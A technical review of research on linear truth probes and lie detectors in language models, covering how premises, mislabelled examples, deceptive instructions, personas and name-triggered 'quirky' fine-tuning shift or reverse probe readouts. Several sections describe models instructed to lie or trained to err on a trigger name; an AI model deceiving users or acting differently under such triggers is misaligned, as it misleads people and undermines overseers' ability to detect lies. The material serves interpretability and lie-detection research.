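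The contradiction index is a₊b₊ + a₋b₋. It is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both, and 0.5 when every output is 0.5. The other measure, polar consistency, has the size

½[(a₊ − b₋)² + (a₋ − b₊)²]

The measure is close to 0 when one statement is accepted as strongly as the other is rejected. It is negative when the "Yes" endings favour one statement and the "No" endings favour the other.

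Sadiekh and colleagues applied the method to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. One dataset formed each pair by adding or removing "not", while another also included rephrased pairs like the one above. In a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, polar consistency differed by only 0.030 between the first two datasets, and the contradiction index by only 0.073. Replacing "not" with "ttt" changed these measures by 0.274 and 0.322, respectively. About half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones contained "not", so the word's presence alone is almost no help in telling them apart. The probes' consistency therefore seems to depend on what "not" means.

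Even so, the consistency was modest. In layers where a probe separated safe from harmful statements at least 75 percent of the time, the median contradiction index was 0.41, about what a probe would score if it gave 0.71 to one statement and 0.29 to the other.

The measures can expose an inconsistent probe, but passing them isn't evidence that a probe tracks truth. In a worked example by Sadiekh and colleagues, a probe that labels the harmful statements true scores almost as well as one that labels the safe ones true. The pairs also contrast harmful statements with safe ones, not false with true, so a direction for what is socially acceptable to assert could pass.

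### Training data that separate truth from its companions

Labels can distinguish truth from the properties that usually accompany it if the training data include cases where the two conflict. *The Truth Was Never Gone* demonstrates this with a game where the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite.

Training a probe only on allies can't separate the true answer from the expected answer, because the two are always the same for allies. When this probe is tested on rivals, where the two answers are always opposite, its AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the expected answer must add up to 1.

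In a Gemma-2-9B model trained by reward to play the game, a probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth with rivals at the final layer, which means it ranked true and false almost perfectly in reverse. A probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000, so the model's activations still separated true from false. However, that probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only be reading a copy of the bit in the prompt.

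*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* extends this approach to ordinary facts in Llama-3.3-70B, with three tests in which truth conflicts with one of its companions.

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model becomes more likely to give a false answer than a true one.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not say so.
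- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for a sum and requires the answer in square brackets. The correct answer breaks the formatting rule and the wrong one follows it.

The table gives the AUROC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

| Training data for the probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, affirmative and negated | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
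| The same statements in a chat format | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| True statements after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Chat-format statements plus forced wrong answers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The likelihood results are evidence against the idea that probes trained on simple statements only detect probable text, which Marks and Tegmark also tested. But the compliance results support the sceptics. Both probes trained on statements had seen negations, yet they almost always ranked the wrong answer in the right format above the correct answer. In the chat-format training data, the user asks for a fact, so a true statement also complies with the request.

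The last probe in the table, which the researchers designed themselves, breaks this link. Its training data include questions with a system prompt instructing the model to give the wrong answer, but the labels still mark the factually correct one. The researchers confirmed that the model assigned the wrong answer more than 99 percent of the two options' combined probability on these questions. So Llama-3.3-70B has a direction that ranks answers by correctness even when correctness conflicts with likelihood, compliance or a character's belief.

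The perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, since the researchers chose the training data to separate truth from both. The score for persona belief is more informative, because the added questions don't mention anyone's beliefs. However, some older probes also passed this test.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) removes style and topic by training a model on texts from an artificial world. Each subject has one correct attribute, and each text lists two subjects with their attributes. In a small fraction of texts, random attributes replace the correct ones. The model can predict the second pair better if it uses the first to infer whether the text is reliable. True and false texts become linearly separable in this model, as they do in large language models, so a truth-like direction can form without differences in style. But the correct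 attribute is also the one that appears most often in training, so the direction could equally represent which claims are most common in the texts.

### What would count as evidence of truth

No set of controls can exclude every property that might accompany truth. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on all three tests above, but its AUROC was only 0.17 when the model played a character with false beliefs and both true and false replies followed the same role prompt. Some other property must have affected its scores. But each new test that a probe passes makes the sceptical explanation less plausible, because the other property would have to match truth in one more situation. Tests are most informative when they involve a property correlated with truth that nobody considered when choosing the training data.

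The three tests in Llama-3.3-70B don't distinguish truth from common belief, since nearly everyone knows that 7 + 6 = 13. A better test would train a probe on ordinary facts and apply it to popular misconceptions that the model labels false under a neutral prompt. A direction for truth should rank these misconceptions below their corrections, while a direction for common belief should rank them above. If the model labels a misconception true, a direction that represents the model's own verdict should also rank it above its correction, an error that Harding's third condition allows for.

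Across 16 models, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes with only two classes, including a version of Bürger and colleagues' TTPD, often confidently labelled statements as true or false when they were neither. Probes trained with a third class for such statements did much better. The two-class probes therefore seem to read something that only partly reflects truth, although the activations contain the information needed to do better.

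Levinstein and Herrmann suggest testing probes with games of chance. If an urn holds six yellow balls and four purple ones, the statement that a randomly drawn ball is purple has a probability of 0.4. Nobody has a prior opinion about an invented urn, so the probe can't be reading common belief, and its score should rise as the share of purple balls increases. But the answer a user would expect also changes with that share, so the test would need a version in which the instructions call for a wrong answer.

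These tests all concern what a probe can read, but Levinstein and Herrmann's first premise also requires the model to use that information. Steering could test both. If a direction represents truth and the model uses it, adding that direction to the activations should change the model's answer about whether a statement is true, but not its answer about whether most people believe the statement or whether Alice does.

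## Do premises and plain instructions turn the truth direction?

Text around a statement can change a probe's output even when it contains no request for anything false. Some of these changes are legitimate. For example, a description of what an urn holds should affect how the model judges a statement about the next draw, but a row of random letters should not.

A probe that gives a different answer in a new context may be working as intended, because the model's representation of the statement can move from the false side to the true side while the truth direction stays fixed. To find out, researchers need to know the correct answer in each context.

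### Premises and hypotheses

Schouten and colleagues study this problem with prompts that contain one or more premises followed by a hypothesis, with each sentence labelled "correct" or "incorrect". In one item, the question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there, and the hypothesis is that the answer is June. The probe reads the activation at the full stop after the hypothesis's label.

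This item comes from EntailmentBank, a collection based on school science questions, so a model may already know the answers. A second dataset, SNLI, describes pictures that the model can't see, so the model has to rely on the premise, apart from some clues in the wording of the hypothesis.

The researchers used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two versions of OLMo 7B, one of them instruction-tuned. They trained one set of probes on hypotheses alone and another on hypotheses preceded by premises labelled correct. Each probe estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers scored four kinds of inconsistency in these probabilities.

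| Error | Change to the premise | What a consistent probe would do |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled premise | Random letters replace the words | Give the same output as with no premise |
| Unrelated premise | A premise with no bearing on the hypothesis replaces it | Give the same output as with no premise |
| Face value | The label changes to "incorrect" | Not move in the same direction as when the label is "correct" |
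| Own judgement | The label changes to "incorrect" | Give the same output as when the label is "correct" |

The face-value error assumes that the model accepts whatever the prompt asserts. The own-judgement error assumes that the model ignores the label and relies on its own judgement of the premise. Either behaviour would be coherent, but for any one hypothesis the two errors add up to at least 1, so no probe can have a low error on both.

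Schouten and colleagues divide every score by the effect of the relevant premise when it is labelled correct. A score of 1 for a scrambled premise therefore means that random letters moved the output as far as that relevant premise did.

### The effect of irrelevant premises

The table gives results for logistic-regression probes on the science questions, at layer 14 of the smaller Llama model and layer 17 of the larger one.

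| Model | Training data | Accuracy with relevant premises | Scrambled-premise error | Unrelated-premise error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Hypotheses alone | 92% | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Llama-2-7B | Hypotheses after premises | 95% | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-13B | Hypotheses alone | 93% | 1.80 | 1.45 |
| Llama-2-13B | Hypotheses after premises | 98% | 0.54 | 0.48 |

For probes trained on hypotheses alone, an irrelevant premise moved the output about as far as a relevant one in the 7B model, and further in the 13B model. Training with premises cut these errors by a third to two-thirds. Part of this improvement may arise because the errors are divided by the response to relevant premises, which is also stronger in probes trained with premises. Even after this training, random letters had about half the effect of a relevant premise.

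Some of the "unrelated" science premises were relevant to the question. They came from a list that the dataset's creators had ranked as potentially relevant but then left out. For a question about why fog reduces visibility, one premise was that clouds and dust block visible light. But this can't explain the effect of random letters or the results on SNLI, where the unrelated premise described a different picture. In Llama-2-7B, such a premise still moved the output 0.96 to 1.13 times as far as a relevant one, depending on the layer.

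Irrelevant text affected Llama-2-7B's own answers too, so the probes are not the only source of error. Schouten and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the words "correct" and "incorrect" as the hypothesis's label. On the science questions, these probabilities had a scrambled-premise error of 0.96 and an unrelated-premise error of 0.90.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* suggests one reason. Models may use earlier sentences to judge how reliable a text is. An unrelated falsehood would then be weak evidence against the next statement, and a prompt that calls random letters correct might be too. Some of the measured error could therefore be reasonable inference. But it's hard to see why such indirect evidence should count as much as a premise that answers the question.

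### Taking a premise at face value

The same Llama-2-7B probes also responded to whether the prompt called a relevant premise correct or incorrect. The probe trained on hypotheses alone assigned an average probability of 0.75 to answers that followed from the premises when the prompt called the premise correct, and 0.61 when it called the premise incorrect. If the model had relied on its own view of the premises, the probability would have been the same in both cases. The probe trained with premises had a face-value error of only 0.08, so it responded almost as if the model accepted whatever the prompt asserted.

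Instruction tuning seems to strengthen this tendency. In the later layers of OLMo 7B, the label on the premise affected the output much more in the instruction-tuned version than in the base one. Schouten and colleagues infer that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, as one would expect from training it to follow the prompt. The comparison covers only one pair of models.

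They also found no layer where a probe was accurate but unaffected by the premises. So these models don't seem to have a context-independent representation of truth that a linear probe could read. If a prompt includes a false premise, the probe's output may reflect what follows from the prompt rather than what is true in the world.

Longer texts can have a similar effect, but only on questions about their subject. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B on general questions, then kept it fixed while the model processed a scripted conversation about its own consciousness. Answers to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" switched sides, while answers to basic science questions stayed on the correct sides. The same happened in a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, where the right answers are less open to dispute. If the whole truth direction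 had turned, the science answers would have switched too. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect, so it matters whether the text describes the model's actual situation or a fictional one.

### The angle with and without a supporting passage

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma directly measured how far context turns the truth direction in four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They wrote four prompts for each statement. Two told the model to answer "Yes" and two told it to answer "No", and one prompt in each pair included a passage of context. They recorded the activation just before the model's reply. One reply is true and the other false, and the difference between their activations is the statement's truth vector. They computed this vector with and without the passage and measured the angle between the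 two.

The passages included fact-checking articles, film synopses and legal texts. In early layers, the two vectors were almost at right angles. Even in the middle layers, where their directions were closest, they were never parallel.

The angle was larger for passages that contradicted the model's stored knowledge than for passages that agreed with it. With contradictory passages, the angle grew again in the later layers of three of the four models. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that agreeing passages reinforce the stored knowledge, whereas contradictory ones compete with it until late in the network.

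To separate the effect of a passage's content from the effect of adding text, the researchers replaced the passages with random letters, random words, grammatical nonsense, Wikipedia paragraphs or passages meant for other statements. At the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradictory passages turned the truth vector 13 to 22 degrees further than these replacements did. Agreeing passages turned it anywhere from 10 degrees less to 2 degrees more than the replacements, so most or all of that turn can come from adding any text. This second result is less certain because the researchers used only statements for which the model gave all four assigned replies, and with agreeing passages it followed the instruction only 41 percent of the time.

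It's also unclear whether these vectors represent truth. Relabelling a true statement as false would reverse both of its truth vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged, so the measured angle doesn't depend on which reply is true. The angle compares two differences between "Yes" and "No" prompts, and may mainly reflect how the passage changes the model's representation of its assigned reply. The team measured an angle for each statement and then averaged the angles. If they had first averaged the vectors over equal numbers of true and false statements, the part that separates "Yes" from "No" would have largely cancelled out.

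Context changed the length of the vectors less than their direction. At the final layer, context made the vectors at most about 8 percent shorter or 16 percent longer, depending on the model and dataset (the squared length was 0.85 to 1.34 times its value without context). The two larger models, Llama and Mistral, tended to distinguish relevant passages from random text by angle, and the two smaller ones, Qwen and SmolLM, by length.

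### Asking the model to judge a statement

A prompt can also include a request for a judgement without any evidence. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two kinds of probe had nearly perpendicular directions for simple, negated and "and" statements about cities. For arithmetic and counting, the directions were more similar in the last layers.

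The wording of the request made little difference. One alternative asked whether the statement was TRUE or FALSE, and another asked whether the model could evaluate the statement's truthfulness, which calls for a yes or no. Probes trained on different templates that asked for a judgement all had high cosine similarity to one another. The direction therefore doesn't seem to depend on the exact word the model is about to output, although "true" and "yes" both express agreement.

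Related evidence comes from questions about the model's own honesty. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers trained separate probes on the model's replies to three follow-up questions about whether it had lied, been honest or given a truthful answer. The probes' median balanced accuracies, which weight lies and honest replies equally, were 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79, respectively. But probes can be similarly accurate without sharing a direction.

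Asking for a judgement also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts in the Llama models. At layer 25 of the 8B model, a probe trained on single operations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple, negated and "and" statements without the request and 1.0 with it. A probe trained on two operations transferred weakly with bare statements but reached 0.96 with the request. In the Gemma models, the clearest gain was in transfer from counting tasks to simple facts.

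This could mean that the request brings out a more general representation of truth. But the probes could also be detecting the model's answer. When the prompt asks for a judgement, a correct sum and a true statement about a city require the same reply, so a direction for that reply would work for both.

### The effect of the word "Answer"

The bare statement ends with a full stop and the template with a colon, so Poulis and colleagues checked whether the final token caused the turn. Replacing the colon with a full stop made almost no difference. But when they removed the word "Answer", so that the prompt ended with the statement, the direction was close to the one for bare statements. So the question alone does not turn the truth direction much.

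Two further controls kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with "Read the following sentence." or the meaningless "Green table running bright." Both turned the direction away from the one for bare statements in most layers, though less than the question did. Neither changed transfer between tasks the way a request for a judgement did. So the final "Answer:" seems to cause much of the turn, and the question adds to it when that cue is present.

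The cue also moves the probe from the end of the statement, which the model has just processed, to the position after "Answer:", where the model is about to generate a reply. The near-right angle therefore reflects both a change of context and a change of position, so it is weak evidence that asking for a judgement changes how the model represents the statement.

### Rotation, strength or threshold

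A moved threshold can't explain most of these results. Schouten and colleagues score each hypothesis by averaging the probe's output when the hypothesis is labeled "correct" with 1 minus the output when it is labeled "incorrect". If irrelevant text raises both outputs by the same amount, the average doesn't change. Poulis and colleagues use AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

Context still moves the activations a long way, which could mislead a detector with a fixed threshold. Adarsh and colleagues measured the squared distance from true replies with context to false replies without it, and from false replies with context to true replies without it. For film synopses in Llama-3.1-8B, the average of the two was 1.88 times the squared distance between true and false replies without context. If the synopsis had only turned and lengthened the truth vector around a fixed midpoint, this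 ratio could be at most about 1.06. The midpoint must therefore have moved by at least 0.9 times the original distance between true and false replies. The effect on a probe depends on how much of this movement lies along the probe's direction.

Changes in strength look small in the same data. If a truth vector became 8 percent shorter and the scatter around it stayed the same, an AUROC of 0.94 would fall only to about 0.92. But strength could matter more in the premise experiments. If random letters weakened the truth signal, the probe's probabilities would move towards 0.5, and Schouten and colleagues would count that shift as an error even if the probe still ranked every hypothesis correctly.

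The best evidence for rotation comes from testing a probe in a new context without retraining it. When Poulis and colleagues applied probes trained on bare statements to the "Is the following correct?" template, AUROC fell sharply in some layers for simple and negated statements. Probes trained on the template itself still separated true statements from false ones, so the signal had changed direction rather than disappeared. The drop was smaller for arithmetic. Premises seem to turn the direction only modestly, since probes trained without them were still 92 or 93 percent accurate when relevant premises were present.

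A difference between separately trained probes is weaker evidence that the truth direction has turned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows this with 14 system prompts for Llama-3.1-8B in the game where the model should deceive rivals. A single probe trained under one reference prompt detected truth on rival trials with AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000. Probes retrained on ally trials for each prompt scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on the same rival trials, which alone would suggest that some prompts reversed the direction. For one prompt, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the single probe 0.986, although both were perfect on ally trials. The true answer is also the expected one on ally trials, so retraining can produce a probe for either.

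A better test would apply both an unchanged probe and a retrained one to the same statement, at the same token, in every context. The table shows what to expect for statements whose truth doesn't depend on the context.

| Effect of the context | AUROC of the unchanged probe | AUROC of the retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold moves | The same, though accuracy may fall | The same |
| The truth signal weakens | Lower, but not below 0.5 | Lower |
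| The truth direction turns | Lower, possibly below 0.5 | The same |

The retrained probe would need training data in which the true answer and the expected answer sometimes differ. The test should also include statements whose truth depends on the context, scored separately. If the unchanged probe's output reverses only on those statements, the context has changed whether the model classifies them as true or false, but not the truth direction.

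## Do false examples, lying instructions and roles reverse the readout?

A prompt can make a false answer the expected one by including examples with wrong labels, instructing the model to lie, or assigning it a role with mistaken views. If a truth probe reverses in such a context, the model's activations may now represent the false claim as true. Or they may still represent the claim as false but also represent the answer the prompt calls for, and the probe may be detecting that answer. The model outputs the same falsehood in both cases, so distinguishing them requires examining its activations.

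### Wrong examples

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters. Each prompt contained up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by a new item to label. In the misleading prompts, they swapped the labels consistently, so every positive review was marked "negative" and every negative one "positive". With 40 examples, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate after swapped labels than after correct ones. On tasks with three or more classes, it increasingly chose the label that the swap would assign rather than a random wrong one.

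To find out where in the network the wrong label arises, they used the logit lens. A model converts the activation from its last layer into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the activation from an earlier layer, which gives the answer the model would output if it stopped there.

In early layers, these answers were about equally accurate after correct and swapped labels. The two accuracies diverged at a "critical layer" that was nearly the same for every task, between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J and between 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B. After that point, accuracy tended to rise with correct labels and fall with swapped ones. Halawi and colleagues call this "overthinking", because on all but one dataset, stopping GPT-J at layer 16 gave better answers than running the whole network.

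They then switched off parts of GPT-J after layer 16. The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets.

| Parts switched off after layer 16 | Accuracy after swapped labels | Accuracy after correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Whole layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Feed-forward units, which process each token separately | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Late attention heads therefore account for almost all of the improvement from stopping early. But in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, none of these changes moved accuracy after swapped labels by more than one point.

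The researchers next looked for attention heads that copy wrong labels. Such a head should attend to the labels of earlier examples, favour examples of the same class as the new item, and make the labels it attends to more probable. They picked the five heads in GPT-J that best matched the first two criteria on a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals. They then confirmed that these heads also met the third. Disabling the five heads, about 1 percent of the model's heads, narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with swapped labels by an average of 38.9 percent on the 14 real datasets. Disabling five random heads had little effect.

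Later work suggests that copying explains only part of the gap. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identifies two more groups of attention heads that help process false examples. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that in Pythia and Llama models, the correct answer again forms in intermediate layers and upper layers override it. But when the examples had varied nonsense labels, the models still shifted probability towards those labels, although there was no single label for a head to copy.

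Model size may also matter. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), larger Qwen3 models were more likely to follow misleading examples. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), up to eight examples with reversed labels made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct less accurate but didn't lead it to adopt the reversed meanings.

Halawi and colleagues tested whether a model treats swapped labels as false or as a new code in which "negative" means positive. When they replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", answers from early layers were no better than chance, so the correct early answers with swapped labels must have come from the words' ordinary meanings.

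These experiments measure the model's readiness to output a label, and a correct answer that no longer shows up through the logit lens may still be readable along another direction. Bao and colleagues tested truth probes more directly by putting worked exam questions in the prompt before a new question and its answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, errors in the worked examples made almost no difference to how well the probes classified the new answer. This suggests that the model still represents whether the answer is correct after seeing wrong examples. But the probes for this model read layer 12, just before the layers where wrong examples take effect in similar models, so the result doesn't show what happens to the truth direction in later layers.

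### Tracking whether a text is reliable

In the artificial world of *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, tracking a text's reliability helps a model predict the text, which suggests why false context would affect a model. The same holds for natural text if true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

As evidence, the researchers cite a collection of news articles in which annotators labelled 2.1 percent of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so a "false" mention may be an accurate report that something didn't happen. The figures may show only that denials tend to appear in the same articles.

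The potential benefit is easy to calculate in the artificial world, where a fraction ρ of texts are reliable and the rest have random attributes. With a very large number of possible attributes, a model that infers reliability from a text's first subject and attribute saves on average

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second attribute. The saving is 1 bit if half the texts are reliable, but only 0.08 bits if 99 percent are. Even in the latter case, a truth direction emerged in a small trained model. It took much longer than learning the facts themselves, appearing after about 7,500 training batches, whereas the model had memorised the facts within 1,000.

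A simplified one-layer model shows how the direction can arise. The model does two things when it processes a subject and an attribute.

1. It adds the attribute it has memorised for that subject and subtracts the attribute in the text.
2. It adds the subject to which that attribute belongs and subtracts the subject in the text.

These terms largely cancel if the pair is true, but remain and make the activation longer if it is false. The model then rescales activations to a standard length, so the rest of the activation, including the signal for the next attribute, shrinks more after a false pair. This makes the model's next prediction less confident. The researchers prove that, in this model, a linear probe can separate true pairs from false ones after the rescaling but not without it.

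They also tested Llama-3-8B on statements about which language a person speaks. After two false statements, the probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average true and false activations at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again.

This mechanism explains a loss of confidence better than it explains a reversal. In the artificial world, an unreliable text could contain any attribute, so a model does best by spreading probability over many answers. A model needs a rule to favour one particular false answer, such as a consistent swap of labels or an instruction to answer incorrectly. Consistent with this distinction, random labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 15 points, about half as much as swapped labels did, although the smaller drop could also arise because some random labels are correct by chance.

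### Instructions to lie

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* asked seven models to label statements as "True" or "False". One prompt described an honest assistant and asked for a correct assessment. Another described an assistant that must always deceive and asked for an incorrect assessment. The table gives the share of affirmative statements that each model labelled correctly.

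| Model | Honest prompt | Deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 92% |

A model that followed the deceptive instruction perfectly would score 0. The researchers describe all the models as following it readily, but only Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B scored close to 0. Even these two labelled 32 and 44 percent of negated statements correctly.

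The team then trained probes on these two models to predict the answer the prompt called for. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, Bürger and colleagues' TTPD method was 83 percent accurate under the honest prompt and 79 percent under the deceptive one. The researchers infer that a single plane in the middle layers predicts the instructed answer under every prompt, and that the model therefore preserves the factual signal.

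Their method can't support this, because they trained a new probe for each prompt and never tested a probe on a different prompt. Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe for the instructed answer is a truth probe with its sign reversed and has the same accuracy. High accuracy under both prompts could therefore occur whether the truth direction stays fixed, rotates or reverses completely. If a single plane did predict the instructed answer under both prompts, it would put false statements on the "true" side under the deceptive one, so it would be evidence of a direction for the answer rather than a stable direction for truth.

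The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of features, most of them inactive at any one time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average features under the honest and deceptive prompts diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while those under the honest and neutral prompts stayed similar. But each average includes both true and false statements, so comparing the averages can show a shift in all the activations, which the word "dishonest" in the prompt might cause, but not a change in the direction that separates true from false.

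Probes have given mixed results when researchers applied them across different prompts. In a game where the model is supposed to deceive rivals, a single probe worked under 14 different instructions to Llama-3.1-8B. But in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, ordinary truth probes fell almost to chance on expectation-inverted statements.

The token position a probe reads may matter too. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), researchers asked a Llama model for the capital of Australia in one word and told it to lie. They applied the logit lens to the tokens between the question and the reply. At the question mark, the late layers predicted "Canberra" with high confidence. Two tokens later, their predictions varied among several wrong cities, and at the last token before the reply they predicted "Melbourne". The model had therefore retrieved the correct answer before it produced the lie, but this doesn't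 show that the correct answer was still readable at the last token.

### Opposite day

In their "opposite day" experiment, Lampinen and colleagues applied a probe fitted on ordinary prompts to a prompt that calls for false answers. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, each once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer word. The probe was a direction that scored correct answers above wrong ones, fitted on questions with no preceding text.

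They then added a short scripted conversation before the questions. The user announces opposite day and asks for reversed answers, and the assistant agrees by saying that it's not opposite day. In the two examples that follow, the assistant says that all Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is a million times larger than the sun. The announcement alone greatly weakened the separation between correct and wrong answers, and adding the examples reversed it. A direction for ethical answers also reversed. Both directions reversed in Qwen3 14B too, though less cleanly. Gemma's own accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99 to 12 percent.

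The researchers suspected that their direction represented the answer expected of the assistant, which is normally the true one. So they refitted it on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day prompts, labelling the answers by fact in both. The new direction separated true from false answers in both contexts, so Gemma's activations still contained this distinction when the model gave reversed answers on opposite day.

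### Playing a role

The refitted direction is the one that reversed for on-topic questions in the conversations about consciousness and chakras. Gemma's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy fell from 78 to 0 percent on questions about chakras and from 86 to 36 percent on questions about its own consciousness, but only from 99 to 95 percent on general facts.

Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to role-play, not to a lasting change in what the model represents as true. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. After the chakra conversation, adding one exchange in which the assistant criticised its earlier replies moved the scores partway back. It made little difference whether Gemma had produced its side of the conversation or the researchers had supplied it. The effect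 was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

A late override like the one Halawi and colleagues found doesn't fit these results well. In Gemma 3 27B, the reversal appeared as soon as factuality became readable, about a third of the way through the network, and persisted in later layers. The same direction didn't rank the topical answers correctly at any earlier stage.

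Still, the reversal doesn't show that the verdict changed, because a direction that fits two contexts may not fit others. Opposite day calls for reversing every answer, while a role calls for false answers only on some topics. The refitted direction could therefore represent something like whether an answer suits the current speaker, with a correction for opposite day. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test a probe trained on data that included role-play, so the facts about chakras may have remained readable along another direction.

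### Models trained to make mistakes for one name

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". They fine-tuned eight open models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 tasks, making 96 "quirky" models.

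Bob's mistakes follow a rule. On addition problems, he accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. When judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he answers based only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. They scored the probes on a scale where 0 percent is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and 100 percent is the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on correct answers with Alice. The best method, a logistic regression that uses the activations for both possible answers, reached 89 percent. When it was trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it still reached 75 percent. Its AUROC in that test was 0.79, where 0.53 corresponds to 0 percent and 0.87 to 100 percent.

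Transfer worked best in the middle layers, while probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues note that probes trained only on Alice's prompts are ambiguous, much like probes trained only on allies in the game with the secret bit. But the truth could still be decoded at the final layer, where a probe trained on correct answers in Bob's prompts had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for the equivalent probe in Alice's prompts.

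The sentence task is especially informative because a model can apply Bob's rule for sentences without working out what they imply. In the addition task, a model probably has to compute the right sum to detect a wrong first digit, so it's unsurprising that a probe can find the right sum. In the transfer from easy to hard questions, logistic regression recovered 83 percent of the gap on the sentence task and 74 percent on addition. So the models represented the correct answer even when they didn't need it for their output.

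Mallen and colleagues mostly fine-tuned by training a small set of added weights, which might leave a model's existing representations unusually intact. When they updated all the weights instead, average recovery across methods fell only from 56 to 53 percent. Varying the style and syntax of the prompts had a larger effect, lowering average recovery in Mistral 7B from 63 to 41 percent.

### A changed verdict or a separate answer

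The quirky models are good evidence that a verdict and an intended answer can coexist. The game in *The Truth Was Never Gone* also has a variant that doesn't state the true bit, so a probe can't simply read a copy of it. The model has to work out the bit from the number of items in two queues and a rule such as "the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q", both given in the prompt.

When the researcher told Gemma-2-9B to deceive rivals in this variant, a probe trained on both allies and rivals was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to an AUROC of 1.000. In the original game, a similar probe was perfect by layer 4. The delay suggests the model computes the true answer even when it is told to say the opposite. However, in a repeat run the model lied in only 55 percent of the rival trials, so the truth may be easier to find here than in a model that always lies.

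*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* provides the strongest evidence of coexistence for assigned roles. The researchers gave models one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and about 100 questions on which the persona is wrong. They placed the persona's false answer and the correct answer after the same persona prompt, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the prompt. The table gives the AUROC in Llama-3.3-70B for ranking correct answers above the persona's answers.

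| Training data for the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.33 |
| True statements after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.82 |
| True and false statements in a chat format | 0.89 |
| Chat-format statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.98 |

The last probe was not trained on any personas, yet it almost always ranked the facts above the persona's claims. Adopting a persona therefore did not reverse the readout along this direction, and the model's activations still distinguished the answers of its default assistant persona from those of its assigned one. The low score for "Did you lie?" shows that a different probe could easily have led to the opposite conclusion.

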